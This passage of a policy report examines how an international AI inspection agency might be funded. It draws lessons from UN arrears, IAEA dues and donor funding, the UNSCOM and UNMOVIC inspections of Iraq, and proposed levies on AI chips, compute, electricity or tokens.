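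These payments hardly reduced the total the United States owed for the regular budget and peacekeeping, which was $4.28 billion at the end of April and $4.26 billion on 30 September. New bills added about $800 million to the debt over those five months, which included the start of the peacekeeping year in July.

But the payments did save the vote. Farhan Haq, a UN spokesman, announced that the United States no longer risked losing it in 2027, according to a 17 September report by RYT9, a Thai news site. The three payments of 2026 come to $987 million, almost exactly what Chen had estimated a year earlier. The State Department did not explain its reasons when Reuters asked, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that Article 19 can push even a government openly hostile to the UN to pay, but only enough to keep its debt just under two years' dues. If Chen's arithmetic holds,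 the United States will have to pay about a full year's dues in 2027 to keep its vote in 2028. Some American commentators would accept losing the vote. The Jerusalem Post's *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, an opinion article, argues that a single vote is not worth billions of dollars.

An American official said in August that any payment would depend on continued reform. The administration wants the UN to modernise its staff pension fund, narrow the work of its political missions and strengthen internal oversight, in addition to the changes to benefits, senior posts and peacekeeping it demanded in the spring. Hiru News reported that the administration's conditions also included moves to counter China's influence. Congress's 2026 spending law also holds back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as open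 audits, protection for whistleblowers, checks on staff for links to terrorism and what the law calls anti-Israel bias.

The UN has made deep cuts, though published figures differ. Devex puts the reduction in the 2026 regular budget at $270 million, or about 7%, while the Congressional Research Service puts it at 15%. The UN is abolishing about 2,900 posts. It has also moved more than 2,000 jobs out of expensive cities such as New York and Geneva, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*.

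These cuts are hard to credit to American persuasion. Guterres launched his reform programme, UN80, in March 2025, when a cash shortage was already forcing the UN to spend less. An organisation missing more than a fifth of its dues will shrink whether or not its members agree that it should. The cuts may not even improve the UN's finances. Guterres told the Fifth Committee in December 2025 that the shortage would persist whatever budget it approved (Global Issues, *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*, 2025). A smaller budget lowers every member's bill, so the UN also collects less from the governments that do pay.

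### Late payment by China

China pays in full but late, a change Chen dates to 2022. By 2024 it had the second-largest unpaid bills, after the United States, for both the regular budget and peacekeeping. Chinese diplomats say China meets its obligations and blame the United States for the crisis. Chen says the claim about obligations is not strictly correct, because China pays after the 30-day deadline.

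In 2025 China still owed $192 million to the regular budget at the end of September and finished paying on 29 October. By then the UN had borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund, which exists to cover gaps between bills and payments, and expected to start on a second reserve in October. According to the United Nations, a senior official told the Fifth Committee that after that it would have only surplus cash from closed tribunals.

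The timing of payments matters more as China's share grows. If the UN spent its 2026 budget evenly, it would use about $288 million a month. According to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026), China still owed about $430 million for the year in early July. That would cover six weeks of spending. Without any American or Chinese money, the other members' 58% of the dues would last seven months. Both countries had paid something by July, which helps explain why the UN's controller expected the cash to last until the end of August. China's final payment arrived on 1 September and the American one two weeks later.

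The controller planned to keep the September meeting of world leaders going, if neither payment came, by "scrounging around and stopping other payments". When the UN depends on two members that pay late, it must choose each summer which bills to leave unpaid. The officials who choose have reason not to offend either government, even if neither has asked them for anything.

Money that arrives in October is also worth less to the UN than the same money in February, because by October managers have frozen hiring and postponed work, and they may not be able to spend it before the year ends. The old rule required the UN to credit unspent money back to members. Officials warned that these credits would cost $1.3 billion in 2027 across the regular budget and peacekeeping, according to the United Nations. The controller told reporters that peacekeeping would have "nearly collapsed", according to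 a United Nations transcript. The rule change of June 2026 removed that danger for four years, but the UN still has to wait for the money. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) holds the United States and China responsible for the crisis.

Refusing to pay and paying eight months late therefore differ less in their effect on an agency's budget than in their legal consequences. Article 19 does not penalize a government that pays late but clears its bill every year, because it never comes near the arrears limit.

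### What withholding has won, and for whom

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has long argued that withholding works if Congress ties it to specific demands. It cites the consensus budget practice of 1986, the lower dues won through the Helms-Biden law, and the UN inspector general's office created in 1994. The timing supports the argument. The Assembly changed its budget practice about sixteen months after Kassebaum-Solomon became law, and it lowered the ceiling on dues about a year after Helms-Biden. In both cases American diplomats could point to a single decision that the Assembly could make in one resolution, and everyone could see whether it had.

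Many of the current demands are much harder to check. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the bureau in charge of UN policy had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for the reforms it wanted. The UN cannot know what it must do to get the money released if the department has no way to tell whether its demands have been met.

Critics answer that withholding reduces American influence and harms work that has nothing to do with the dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress think that unpaid bills make it harder to win support for reform, and that China or Russia may fill the gap the United States leaves. Others support the cuts and doubt that the UN is worth the money. The United Nations reported that in 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, publicly criticised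 "one Member State" that was able to pay and had not.

The damage to unrelated work is easier to show. Before the August notice, the United States had withheld about $153 million over specific policies, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. That is less than 8% of the $2.04 billion it owed to the regular budget at the time. The rest was owed to a common pool that pays for many kinds of work, including interpretation and human rights investigations. During an earlier shortage, in the winter of 2023, the UN turned off the heating at its New York headquarters and temporarily closed its Geneva office. For many years the UN also covered gaps in peacekeeping budgets by delaying payments to the countries that supplied soldiers, so those countries, many of them poor, were in effect lending it the money that richer members had not paid.

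Shortages can also delay reform. Moving staff, merging offices and replacing old computer systems cost money upfront, and managers trying to meet next month's payroll have little time to plan these changes. Chen argues that the UN should explain this more forcefully to governments that see withholding as a way to make the organization more efficient.

Other governments have copied the practice. Chen notes that over the past decade, delegations have routinely "disassociated" themselves from paying for parts of the budget they dislike. For the 2024 budget, those parts included a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria and several decisions of the Human Rights Council. If every member paid only for the work it approved of, dues would in practice become earmarked contributions.

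Whether a demand deserved to succeed depends partly on who would gain from it.

| Demand | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Budget decisions by consensus (1985) | Practice since 1986 | Every member can object, but large payers gain most |
| Regular dues capped at 22% (1999) | In force since 2001 | The United States, at the expense of other members |
| Independent inspectors and open audits (1990s and 2026) | Partly met | All members |
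| Lower staff costs and fewer senior posts (2026) | Budget and staff cuts under way | All payers, though countries that rely on UN services may lose |
| No money for work with Palestinians (since 1983) | The United States withholds its share | The United States and governments that share its view |
| Moves to counter China's influence (2026) | Not known | The United States and its allies |

The clearest victory in the table is the 22% ceiling, which served the country that was withholding its dues. Open audits would help every member, since no government wants its dues stolen or wasted, but the demand for them has made less progress. The 2026 spending law required written agreements giving American auditors timely access to the finances of each organisation receiving the money. In June the State Department reported that it had not reached such an agreement with any UN body.

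One explanation is that the ceiling needed a single vote, whereas access for auditors needs an agreement with each organisation. Another is that a government can give up its demand for better audits in exchange for a lower bill. Article 19 treats the two demands alike, because the penalty depends on how much a member owes, whatever its reasons for not paying. A member of an AI agency could withhold its dues until inspectors both protected companies' secrets properly and visited its own data centres less often. The other members might think the first demand reasonable and the second an abuse, but they would have to grant both to get the money.

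## Who pays for weapons inspections, and what do donors get in return?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could copy its main funding rule, under which members' dues pay for the inspectors, while donors may pay for equipment, laboratory work and outside experts. The rule is meant to keep inspectors independent of donors, but it also limits how many inspectors the IAEA can hire, because members rarely let the dues grow.

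### Dues and donations at the IAEA

In 2022 the IAEA's regular budget was $417.9 million. It spent $160.6 million of this on safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, at more than 1,300 sites in 188 countries. The United States paid $105 million in dues, about a quarter of the total. A few members also gave $118.5 million in voluntary cash, 76% of it from the United States, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

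The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as for 2025. The 2026 figures below come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) and exclude the separate fund for technical cooperation, which helps developing countries use nuclear technology in fields such as medicine and farming.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $417.9 million | €442.1 million |
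| Regular budget for safeguards | $160.6 million | €172.4 million |
| Voluntary money, all programmes | $118.5 million received | €187.6 million sought |
| Voluntary money for safeguards | $27.4 million received | €51.3 million sought |
| Voluntary share of safeguards money | 15% | 23% if donors give it all |

The IAEA lists the work it hopes donors will pay for as "unfunded". The total for this work has grown much faster than the dues. It rose from €87.6 million in 2018 to €149.5 million in 2023, according to figures collected by Mayhew and Kirsten in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*. It has now more than doubled in eight years, while the regular budget for operations has risen by 20% before adjusting for inflation.

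The IAEA has little income of its own. Interest, laboratory fees, publications and similar sources should bring in €6.7 million in 2026, or 1.5% of the regular budget.

### Why the budget hardly grows

The IAEA plans its budget two years at a time. The director-general sends a draft to member states early in the year before the two-year period starts. A working group then bargains over the draft, led by one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. After that, the 35-member Board of Governors recommends a budget to the General Conference, where every member state has a seat.

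The IAEA's Board of Governors and General Conference must each approve the budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). The General Conference can only approve the Board's proposal or send it back with recommendations. If all 35 governors vote, 12 can block a budget, so a large contributor on the Board has no veto of its own but needs only 11 allies. The United States has, in practice, a permanent seat on the Board.

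Since the 1980s members have mostly held the budget to "zero real growth", meaning it rises only with inflation. John Carlson and John Tilemann, in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, trace the policy to the Geneva Group, a set of mainly Western governments that coordinated to hold down the costs of UN bodies. One exception came in 2003, when members agreed to a real increase of 10% spread over several years.

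Under this policy, the budget has also fallen behind inflation. In 2022 the IAEA calculated that it needed 11.6% more for 2023 to keep its purchasing power, but members gave it 6.6%. For 2026 and 2027 the secretariat again proposed zero real growth, but members agreed on "zero nominal growth", which means no increase, even for inflation. With prices expected to rise 3.8% a year, this cuts the planned budget by about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, because the second year's inflation adds to the first. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* warned that repeated budgets of this kind amount to real cuts and cannot continue for long.

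Safeguards compete with aid for the remaining money. Mayhew and Kirsten say the main sticking point in the negotiations is the balance between promoting nuclear technology and policing it. The G77 (2026), speaking for developing countries, insisted in February that savings must not harm technical cooperation. If an AI agency both inspected developers and helped poorer countries use AI, its members would probably have the same argument in every budget round.

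### The discount for poorer members

The IAEA adjusts the UN scale of assessments to set its members' contributions, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25%, so the 22% ceiling that Congress won at the UN does not apply at the IAEA. The smallest payers keep their minimum of 0.001%. The IAEA multiplies every other member's UN share by 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%. China's rate is therefore 19.2%, up from 11.6% in 2021.

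The IAEA calculates members' contributions to safeguards separately. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and most of these countries were poor. In 1971 the IAEA's members agreed to give poorer members a discount, known as shielding, on the cost of safeguards, and richer members paid the difference.

Members began to phase out the discount in 2006, more slowly for poorer countries. Only the least developed countries still benefit, and they pay 88% of their base rate for safeguards. On the current timetable, they will pay the full rate from 2032. Thirty-two members, most of them rich, cover the shortfall.

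The discount now involves very little money. A least developed country at the UN's maximum rate for such countries, 0.01%, has an IAEA base rate of about 0.0096%. Its full share of the €172.4 million for safeguards would be about €16,600, and the discount saves it €2,000. Even if all of the forty-odd least developed countries were members and paid at this rate, the discount would cost the 32 richer members less than €100,000 in total. The discount once helped persuade poor countries to accept an inspection system they had not asked for. An AI agency might need a similar discount at first, though the IAEA's members will have taken more than sixty years to remove theirs.

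### Late dues at two inspectorates

The United States and China were both still behind on their IAEA dues in early September 2026, according to APLN. Together they owe about 45% of the regular budget. In June, the director-general, Rafael Grossi, had warned that the IAEA could pay for operations only until mid-August. The European Union complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half the members had not yet paid, including some with the largest bills. The IAEA was still operating in September, but it is unclear how much the United States owed by then or whether it has since paid.

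Part of the delay is routine, as it is at the UN. The United States usually pays about 70% of each year's dues from its budget for the following financial year, which starts in October. If that is still the practice, about €77 million of its 2026 dues, or two months of the IAEA's regular spending, could not have arrived before then. Dues still unpaid in September are therefore weak evidence that Washington is putting pressure on the IAEA.

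The shortages keep returning. The Japan Times (2023) reported a gap of about €220 million in a €650 million budget, and the United States and China owed the most. Payments improved in 2024, but the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) again referred to a "serious liquidity situation" in November 2025. Members have been discussing a larger reserve. As at the UN, a member risks losing its vote only when it owes two years' dues. APLN credits this rule with preventing long defaults and calls the current delays "bullying behaviour".

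The link to American non-payment is clearer at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of banned weapons. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff she would pause operational activities in December. For more than a decade, American governments have wanted banned munitions in Syria destroyed, and the organisation might have to suspend that work.

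### Earmarked help for safeguards

Donors usually support safeguards through national support programmes. The United States set up the first in 1977, partly because members thought the IAEA should carry out inspections and leave research to governments. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had programmes. Mayhew and Kirsten note that donors usually earmark the money for specific activities.

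Every two years the IAEA's safeguards department publishes a list of what it needs, such as better cameras or training, and turns the list into requests called tasks. A government can accept a task and pay for it in cash, or have its own laboratories do the work. Of the 410 tasks in 2022, the United States had accepted 105, France 29, Russia 12 and China 3. A committee from four US government departments and agencies decides which tasks the United States will accept and fund.

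The IAEA formally sets the priorities, and donors choose from them. But GAO reports that officials draw up requests with each country's interests and resources in mind. A need that no donor is likely to support may never become a request. Donors can also do research first and offer the result later. Two American national laboratories used US government money to develop an automatic way to check uranium cylinders, following up a 2007 IAEA proposal. In 2013 the IAEA saw their results and asked for a prototype, which it received in 2022. The IAEA probably got a tool it wanted, but American laboratories had done much of the design before the formal request.

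In the 2022 financial year, the US nuclear security agency spent $103 million at home and abroad on research and other work that could help IAEA safeguards. That was equal to nearly two-thirds of the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards, and none of the money passed through the IAEA. An AI inspectorate might depend on outsiders even more, since the companies and governments that build the best models would also know most about testing them.

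Governments also use voluntary contributions to pay some of the people who work at the IAEA. In 2022 these contributions covered the salaries of 35 "cost-free experts", specialists whom the IAEA could not find among its staff or afford from its regular budget, and who stay for one to seven years. They also covered 24 junior officers, who usually stay for two years. None of these people were inspectors, but some evaluated data or analysed how countries produce nuclear fuel, which can influence what inspectors look for.

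Government laboratories in some donor countries, including the United States and Australia, also analyse the dust and other samples that inspectors collect. The American laboratories' work was worth $4.5 million in 2022. To reduce the risk of bias, the IAEA hides where samples came from and can send them to laboratories in more than one country. These precautions cost little and don't depend on donors' good intentions.

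Donors pay for a larger share of the IAEA's other work than of safeguards. Its programme to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage has €7.3 million from the regular budget in 2026 and needs €43 million from donors. When members set up a fund for this work in 2002, they considered paying for it through dues but chose voluntary contributions, with no target for each country.

Since 2021 the IAEA has also signed agreements with seven nongovernmental or quasi-governmental bodies to get more help with safeguards. One is the Rosatom Technical Academy, which belongs to Russia's state nuclear company. GAO did not establish whether any of the seven gave money. Under a comparable arrangement at an AI agency, a leading developer would help design tests that it might later have to pass.

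### No voluntary money for inspectors' pay

The IAEA pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from its regular budget. Its officials told GAO that they cannot rely on voluntary contributions for core work because the money is not guaranteed. The rule also keeps inspectors from owing their jobs to a country that wants a particular inspection.

A flat budget limits the number of inspectors, however much donors offer. A donor can give the IAEA cameras for a new reactor without paying for the inspector who visits it. Suppose an inspector's pay, benefits and travel cost €200,000 a year. The inflation that members chose not to cover takes about €6.5 million from the safeguards budget in 2026, enough for 33 such posts, and €13.3 million in 2027, enough for 66. The IAEA can make some of the savings elsewhere, but salaries and benefits take up 74% of its regular budget for operations, so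 it cannot protect every job.

The same governments can therefore keep the dues low and choose which extra work to fund. APLN says some governments do this as a deliberate policy. It warns that the money may give donors "disproportionate influence" and make the IAEA seem less neutral. Poorer members lose most, because they can vote on the regular budget but have no say over an American or French donation.

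### Monitoring in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA already inspected Iran's declared nuclear material and paid for this from dues. The deal added closer monitoring, which the IAEA's Board authorised "subject to the availability of funds". GAO reported in 2016 that the IAEA expected the added monitoring to cost about $10 million a year beyond its existing safeguards budget. Donors were to pay for all of it in the first year, after which the IAEA planned to move inspectors' pay and travel into the regular budget.

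This arrangement was an exception, at least temporarily, to the normal separation between inspectors and donors. It also left part of the monitoring dependent on money from governments that had quarrelled with Iran for years. The United States left the deal in 2018 but kept paying. In November 2023 the American ambassador to the IAEA announced €1 million for monitoring in Iran over the following year (Holgate, 2023, *U.S. Statement*). The IAEA needed €2.2 million, and she asked other members for the rest.

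The United States decided how much to give and which activity in which country the money would fund. The IAEA had estimated the cost, and still selected the inspectors, planned their visits and decided what to report. Unlike the donors, Iran could refuse individual inspectors, as any inspected country can. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of several experienced ones. Their replacements needed time to learn the sites, regardless of how much donors paid.

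The regular budget could have covered the amount, which was about 1.3% of what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2023. That would have removed any suspicion that Iran's opponents were paying for the monitoring, but members would have faced a larger bill or cuts elsewhere. To avoid this, they left part of the monitoring, one of the IAEA's most disputed tasks, to voluntary contributions, even though most governments would hardly have noticed the extra cost.

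There is little sign that donors' money influenced the IAEA's findings. In 2017 and 2018 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, while President Trump, whose government was its largest donor, was attacking the deal. It kept reporting this for about a year after he withdrew. European governments also gave money and wanted the deal to survive, so the case is an imperfect test of donor influence. Still, the US government had hoped for a report that would justify its withdrawal and did not get one.

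Donors are more likely to influence what the IAEA examines than what it finds. The agency had the money to watch Iran closely because rich countries cared about Iran. A suspicious programme in a country that no donor worried about might get only the checks that dues could cover. Readers of the IAEA's reports could not detect this influence, because every finding in them could still be correct.

Iran objected mainly to the intelligence behind the inspectors' questions, particularly from Israel, and to what it saw as political pressure on the IAEA. Its allies have also disputed the legal basis for the reports. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026), speaking also for China and Iran, argued that the Security Council resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Board should no longer discuss the matter. Britain, France and Germany had tried to restore the old UN sanctions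 before that date, but Russia, China and Iran consider that step void. If the resolution has expired, the extra monitoring has lost its mandate, and more donations would not restore it.

By then the IAEA's problem was access, because its inspectors had left Iran after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025. Rowe (2026), in *IAEA's inability to enter Iran prevents oversight of nuclear program*, reported that the IAEA had issued its last report on the programme just before further American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. In September, APLN reported that inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power station but not at the other facilities. The United States had helped pay for the monitoring and then bombed some of the sites, which gave Iran an obvious reason to distrust the inspectors even if American money never changed a report.

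### The American walkout of 1982

The United States once stopped paying the IAEA over a dispute that had little to do with how the agency ran inspections. In June 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. At the General Conference in September 1982, members voted 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegates, which barred them from taking part. The American delegation walked out. The US government then suspended its participation in the IAEA and withheld its dues while it reconsidered its membership.

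The United States returned in February 1983, after the director-general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Arab members kept recording objections to Israel's credentials, but the conference did not reject the credentials again. Congress has since repeatedly made funding for the IAEA conditional on Israel's right to take part.

The United States got what it wanted within five months, far sooner than in its disputes over UN dues. Its demand was simple, and Blix could meet it with a written assurance. The IAEA also needed American nuclear expertise and political support, so it is impossible to say how much the unpaid dues mattered on their own. American officials thought the vote had unlawfully excluded a member, while many Arab governments thought the offence was bombing a reactor under safeguards, and that the largest payer had used its position to protect the country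 responsible.

### Two inspection bodies for Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had more serious problems with donors than the IAEA has had. The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear program.

UNSCOM had to start quickly and had few specialists of its own, so governments lent it experts and mostly kept paying their salaries. They also lent aircraft, including an American U-2 spy plane. Because Iraq hid weapons and documents, UNSCOM also asked governments for intelligence. By the mid-1990s, its inspectors were intercepting Iraqi communications with equipment and help from foreign intelligence services.

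The inspectors found and destroyed large quantities of weapons. But in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had used the inspection teams as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Throughout the inspections, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and these reports gave it evidence. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

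In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. UNMOVIC received 0.8% of Iraq's oil export revenue, which the UN controlled under the oil-for-food programme. It employed its inspectors on UN contracts and trained them itself. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

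UNSCOM, like UNMOVIC after it, received 0.8% of the oil money from the start of the programme in December 1996, so this funding alone does not explain UNMOVIC's independence. Before then, UNSCOM used government contributions and Iraqi assets frozen abroad.

| Body and period | Main source of money | Who employed most of the experts | Spying by a member government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM, 1991–96 | Governments and frozen Iraqi assets | Governments | Reported for the last part of the period |
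| UNSCOM, 1996–98 | 0.8% of Iraqi oil revenue | Governments | Reported |
| UNMOVIC, 2000–07 | 0.8% of Iraqi oil revenue | The UN | No comparable scandal |

The reported spying at UNSCOM continued after its funding changed in 1996. The staffing rules changed in 2000 while the source of money stayed the same, and no similar scandal followed. Staffing and the rules on intelligence therefore explain more of the difference than money does. The comparison is limited because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003 and had UNSCOM's disgrace as a warning. UNMOVIC also still borrowed some equipment, including American U-2 planes.

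The oil money still mattered, because a body that cannot pay salaries has to take the staff governments offer it. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil through the programme, so the 0.8% share for inspections came to roughly $510 million over less than seven years. UNMOVIC used money from this share to recruit and train inspectors for almost three years while Iraq refused to let them in. An agency that depended on annual donations would have struggled to keep those inspectors.

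No single government could cut off this income in response to an unwelcome report. In early 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had not fully accounted for its old weapons, but that his inspectors had found no stockpiles. The United States, which was preparing to invade on the grounds that Iraq had stockpiles, could not stop his reports by withholding money. It invaded anyway, and the inspectors had to leave.

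The Security Council could impose the charge because, under sanctions, Iraq could legally sell its oil only through the UN. Iraq could stop the payments only by halting those sales, which would have cost it far more than the inspectors did. An AI agency would have no such leverage over the United States or China, which can both veto anything the Security Council tries to impose on them.

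## Could a levy on compute or AI revenue fund the agency?

An AI agency couldn't draw on a sanctioned country's oil revenue, as UNMOVIC did, but the companies it inspected could easily afford to fund it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. An agency costing $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for enforcement, would need about 0.07% of that.

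Governments could draw on this money in two ways. They could charge companies a levy on what they buy, run or sell, such as chips or AI services. Or they could keep paying dues themselves, but set each country's share by the compute it hosts instead of its national income. A government could still withhold these dues, as the United States has done at the UN. Of the two options, only a levy on companies could give the agency money that no parliament has to approve each year.

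### What companies could pay on

| Base of the levy | Charge that would raise $500 million a year | Existing records | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | 0.43% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2025 | Invoices of a few chip companies | Smuggling, or chips from countries outside the scheme |
| Installed AI chips | $50 each on 10 million chips | No complete register | Undeclared data centres |
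| Large training runs | $10 million each on 50 runs | Developers' and cloud companies' logs | Splitting one run into several |
| Data-centre electricity | 0.12 cents per kilowatt-hour | Utility meters | Moving abroad, or generating power on site |
| AI revenue | 1% of $50 billion in sales | Company accounts | Selling AI as part of another product |

The chip and run counts and the $50 billion of sales are round figures for illustration. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $115 billion of data-centre products in that year and has grown since, so the rate on chips would now be lower. The electricity rate uses the International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, cited in Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. That estimate covers all data centres, not only those that run AI.

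A levy on new chips would need the fewest collectors, because a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. It would have to be charged when chips leave the factory, because a tax on sales would miss the chips Google designs for its own data centres. Even then, the levy would miss every chip already installed, and it would tax universities and hospitals that buy chips for harmless work.

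Installed chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find them through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence. Chips that measured and reported their own use would make this simpler, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such metering among the mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard governance requires. But an inspectorate would need a register of chips anyway, so billing from it would add little work. Few owners would hide a chip that costs about $31,000 just to avoid a levy of $50 a year.

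At an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale worked out a formula for taxing training runs. The tax would be *c* × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), *D* is the size of the training data in bytes, and *c* is a rate that the authorities set. In their example, a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, which makes *c* about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. A small model that detects skin cancer would owe almost nothing. The formula is close to a tax on training compute, because the compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with *P* × *D*.

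The formula also stops developers from reducing their tax by splitting up the training data. Because the tax is proportional to the data, a developer that trains on nine batches of 5 terabytes pays as much as one that uses all 45 at once. An exemption for small runs would make splitting worthwhile again, since each batch might be exempt. Sammet and Wale would therefore require every model to carry a record of the data used in its earlier training. They set the tax at 200 times the cost of the training run because they wanted to slow development. An agency that only wanted income would charge far less, but it would still depend on a few dozen payers.

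Electricity use is the best measured of the possible bases for a levy. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use. But electricity meters don't record what the power was used for. A levy on all of a data centre's electricity would make banks and video services pay for the inspection of AI developers, while a levy on AI use alone would need rules for services such as search engines, which now combine AI with other computing.

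A company's accounts show its revenue, but it is hard to work out how much came from AI or from a particular country. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes taxing tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which AI companies already bill for. With a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold to a final user, and the user's country would collect it. Only the company knows exactly how many tokens a model has used, because some models write reasoning that customers never see. Cloud companies would therefore check the count against their own logs. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues regard the first two steps as unsolved technical problems. None of the three steps would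 cover a business that runs an open-source model on its own machines.

The American investor Mark Cuban has suggested a flat tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A tax of 50 cents would raise $500 million per quadrillion tokens. Google said in October 2025 that its services were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, many of them in free products such as search. But a flat tax would raise prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest models, some of which cost less than 50 cents per million tokens.

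The main problem with funding an inspectorate through a levy on revenue or tokens is that the levy misses models that aren't sold. A developer that kept its most powerful system for its own research would owe nothing on it, even though inspectors might spend more time on that system than on any other. A charge on installed chips would cover that system too.

Companies would pass on much of any levy to their customers. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could push out users who can barely afford AI now. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares taxing AI computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". These objections are serious for a 10% tax, or for one that costs 200 times as much as the training, but they matter little for a rate below half a per cent, which is smaller than normal changes in the price of chips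 or power.

### Where published proposals would send the money

Most people who propose AI taxes want the money for something other than inspections. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% on revenue from AI models in Europe to pay into a fund for culture and content creation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. At those rates, raising about $500 million for an agency would take between $33 billion and $50 billion of taxable sales. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants certain AI companies to give half their shares to a national fund that would make payments to Americans, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Irwin and colleagues want to make up for the income tax that governments would lose if AI took over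 people's jobs.

Faivre and Cen make a case for taxing AI to pay for its oversight, but they are writing about national regulators. Their precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which charges tobacco companies fees that help pay for tobacco regulation. They contrast this steady income with the funding of the US government's centre for AI standards, which has to ask Congress for money every year. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2026. They add that revenue from a tax on AI companies may not reach any regulator unless the law reserves it for that purpose.

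Christoph's plan is more international. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training and auction permits to use it, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. The proceeds could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists a share of company profits or tax revenue, and a global development fund, among the ways to spread the gains from AI. Sammet and Wale would let an international body supervise their tax and negotiate how to distribute the proceeds. The main candidates for funding are social programmes and AI safety research.

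An agency would therefore compete with other claimants for the same revenue. It would need far less money than a national welfare system, but it would also have fewer supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes governments that fear for their revenue because so much of it comes from taxing labour. A finance minister who had just won a fight over a new AI tax would have little reason to send part of the proceeds to inspectors abroad.

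### Dues scaled to compute

Before governments could pay dues in proportion to compute, they would have to agree how to measure it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters and gives the United States about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese clusters are harder to find. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the United States 45% of data-centre electricity use and China 25%. The table applies each measure to a $500 million budget.

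| Payer | UN scale | Data-centre electricity, 2024 | AI supercomputers, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110 million | $225 million | $375 million |
| China | $100 million | $125 million | $75 million |
| All others | $290 million | $150 million | $50 million |

If the scale were based on supercomputers, the United States would pay more than three times as much as on the UN scale, and China would pay a quarter less. The American bill of $375 million would still be only about half of what the country owes each year for the UN's regular budget. The 75% share would be a greater obstacle than the amount, because the United States fought long for a 22% ceiling at the UN and would be unlikely to accept such a large one here. If it did accept and then stopped paying, the agency would lose three-quarters of its income.

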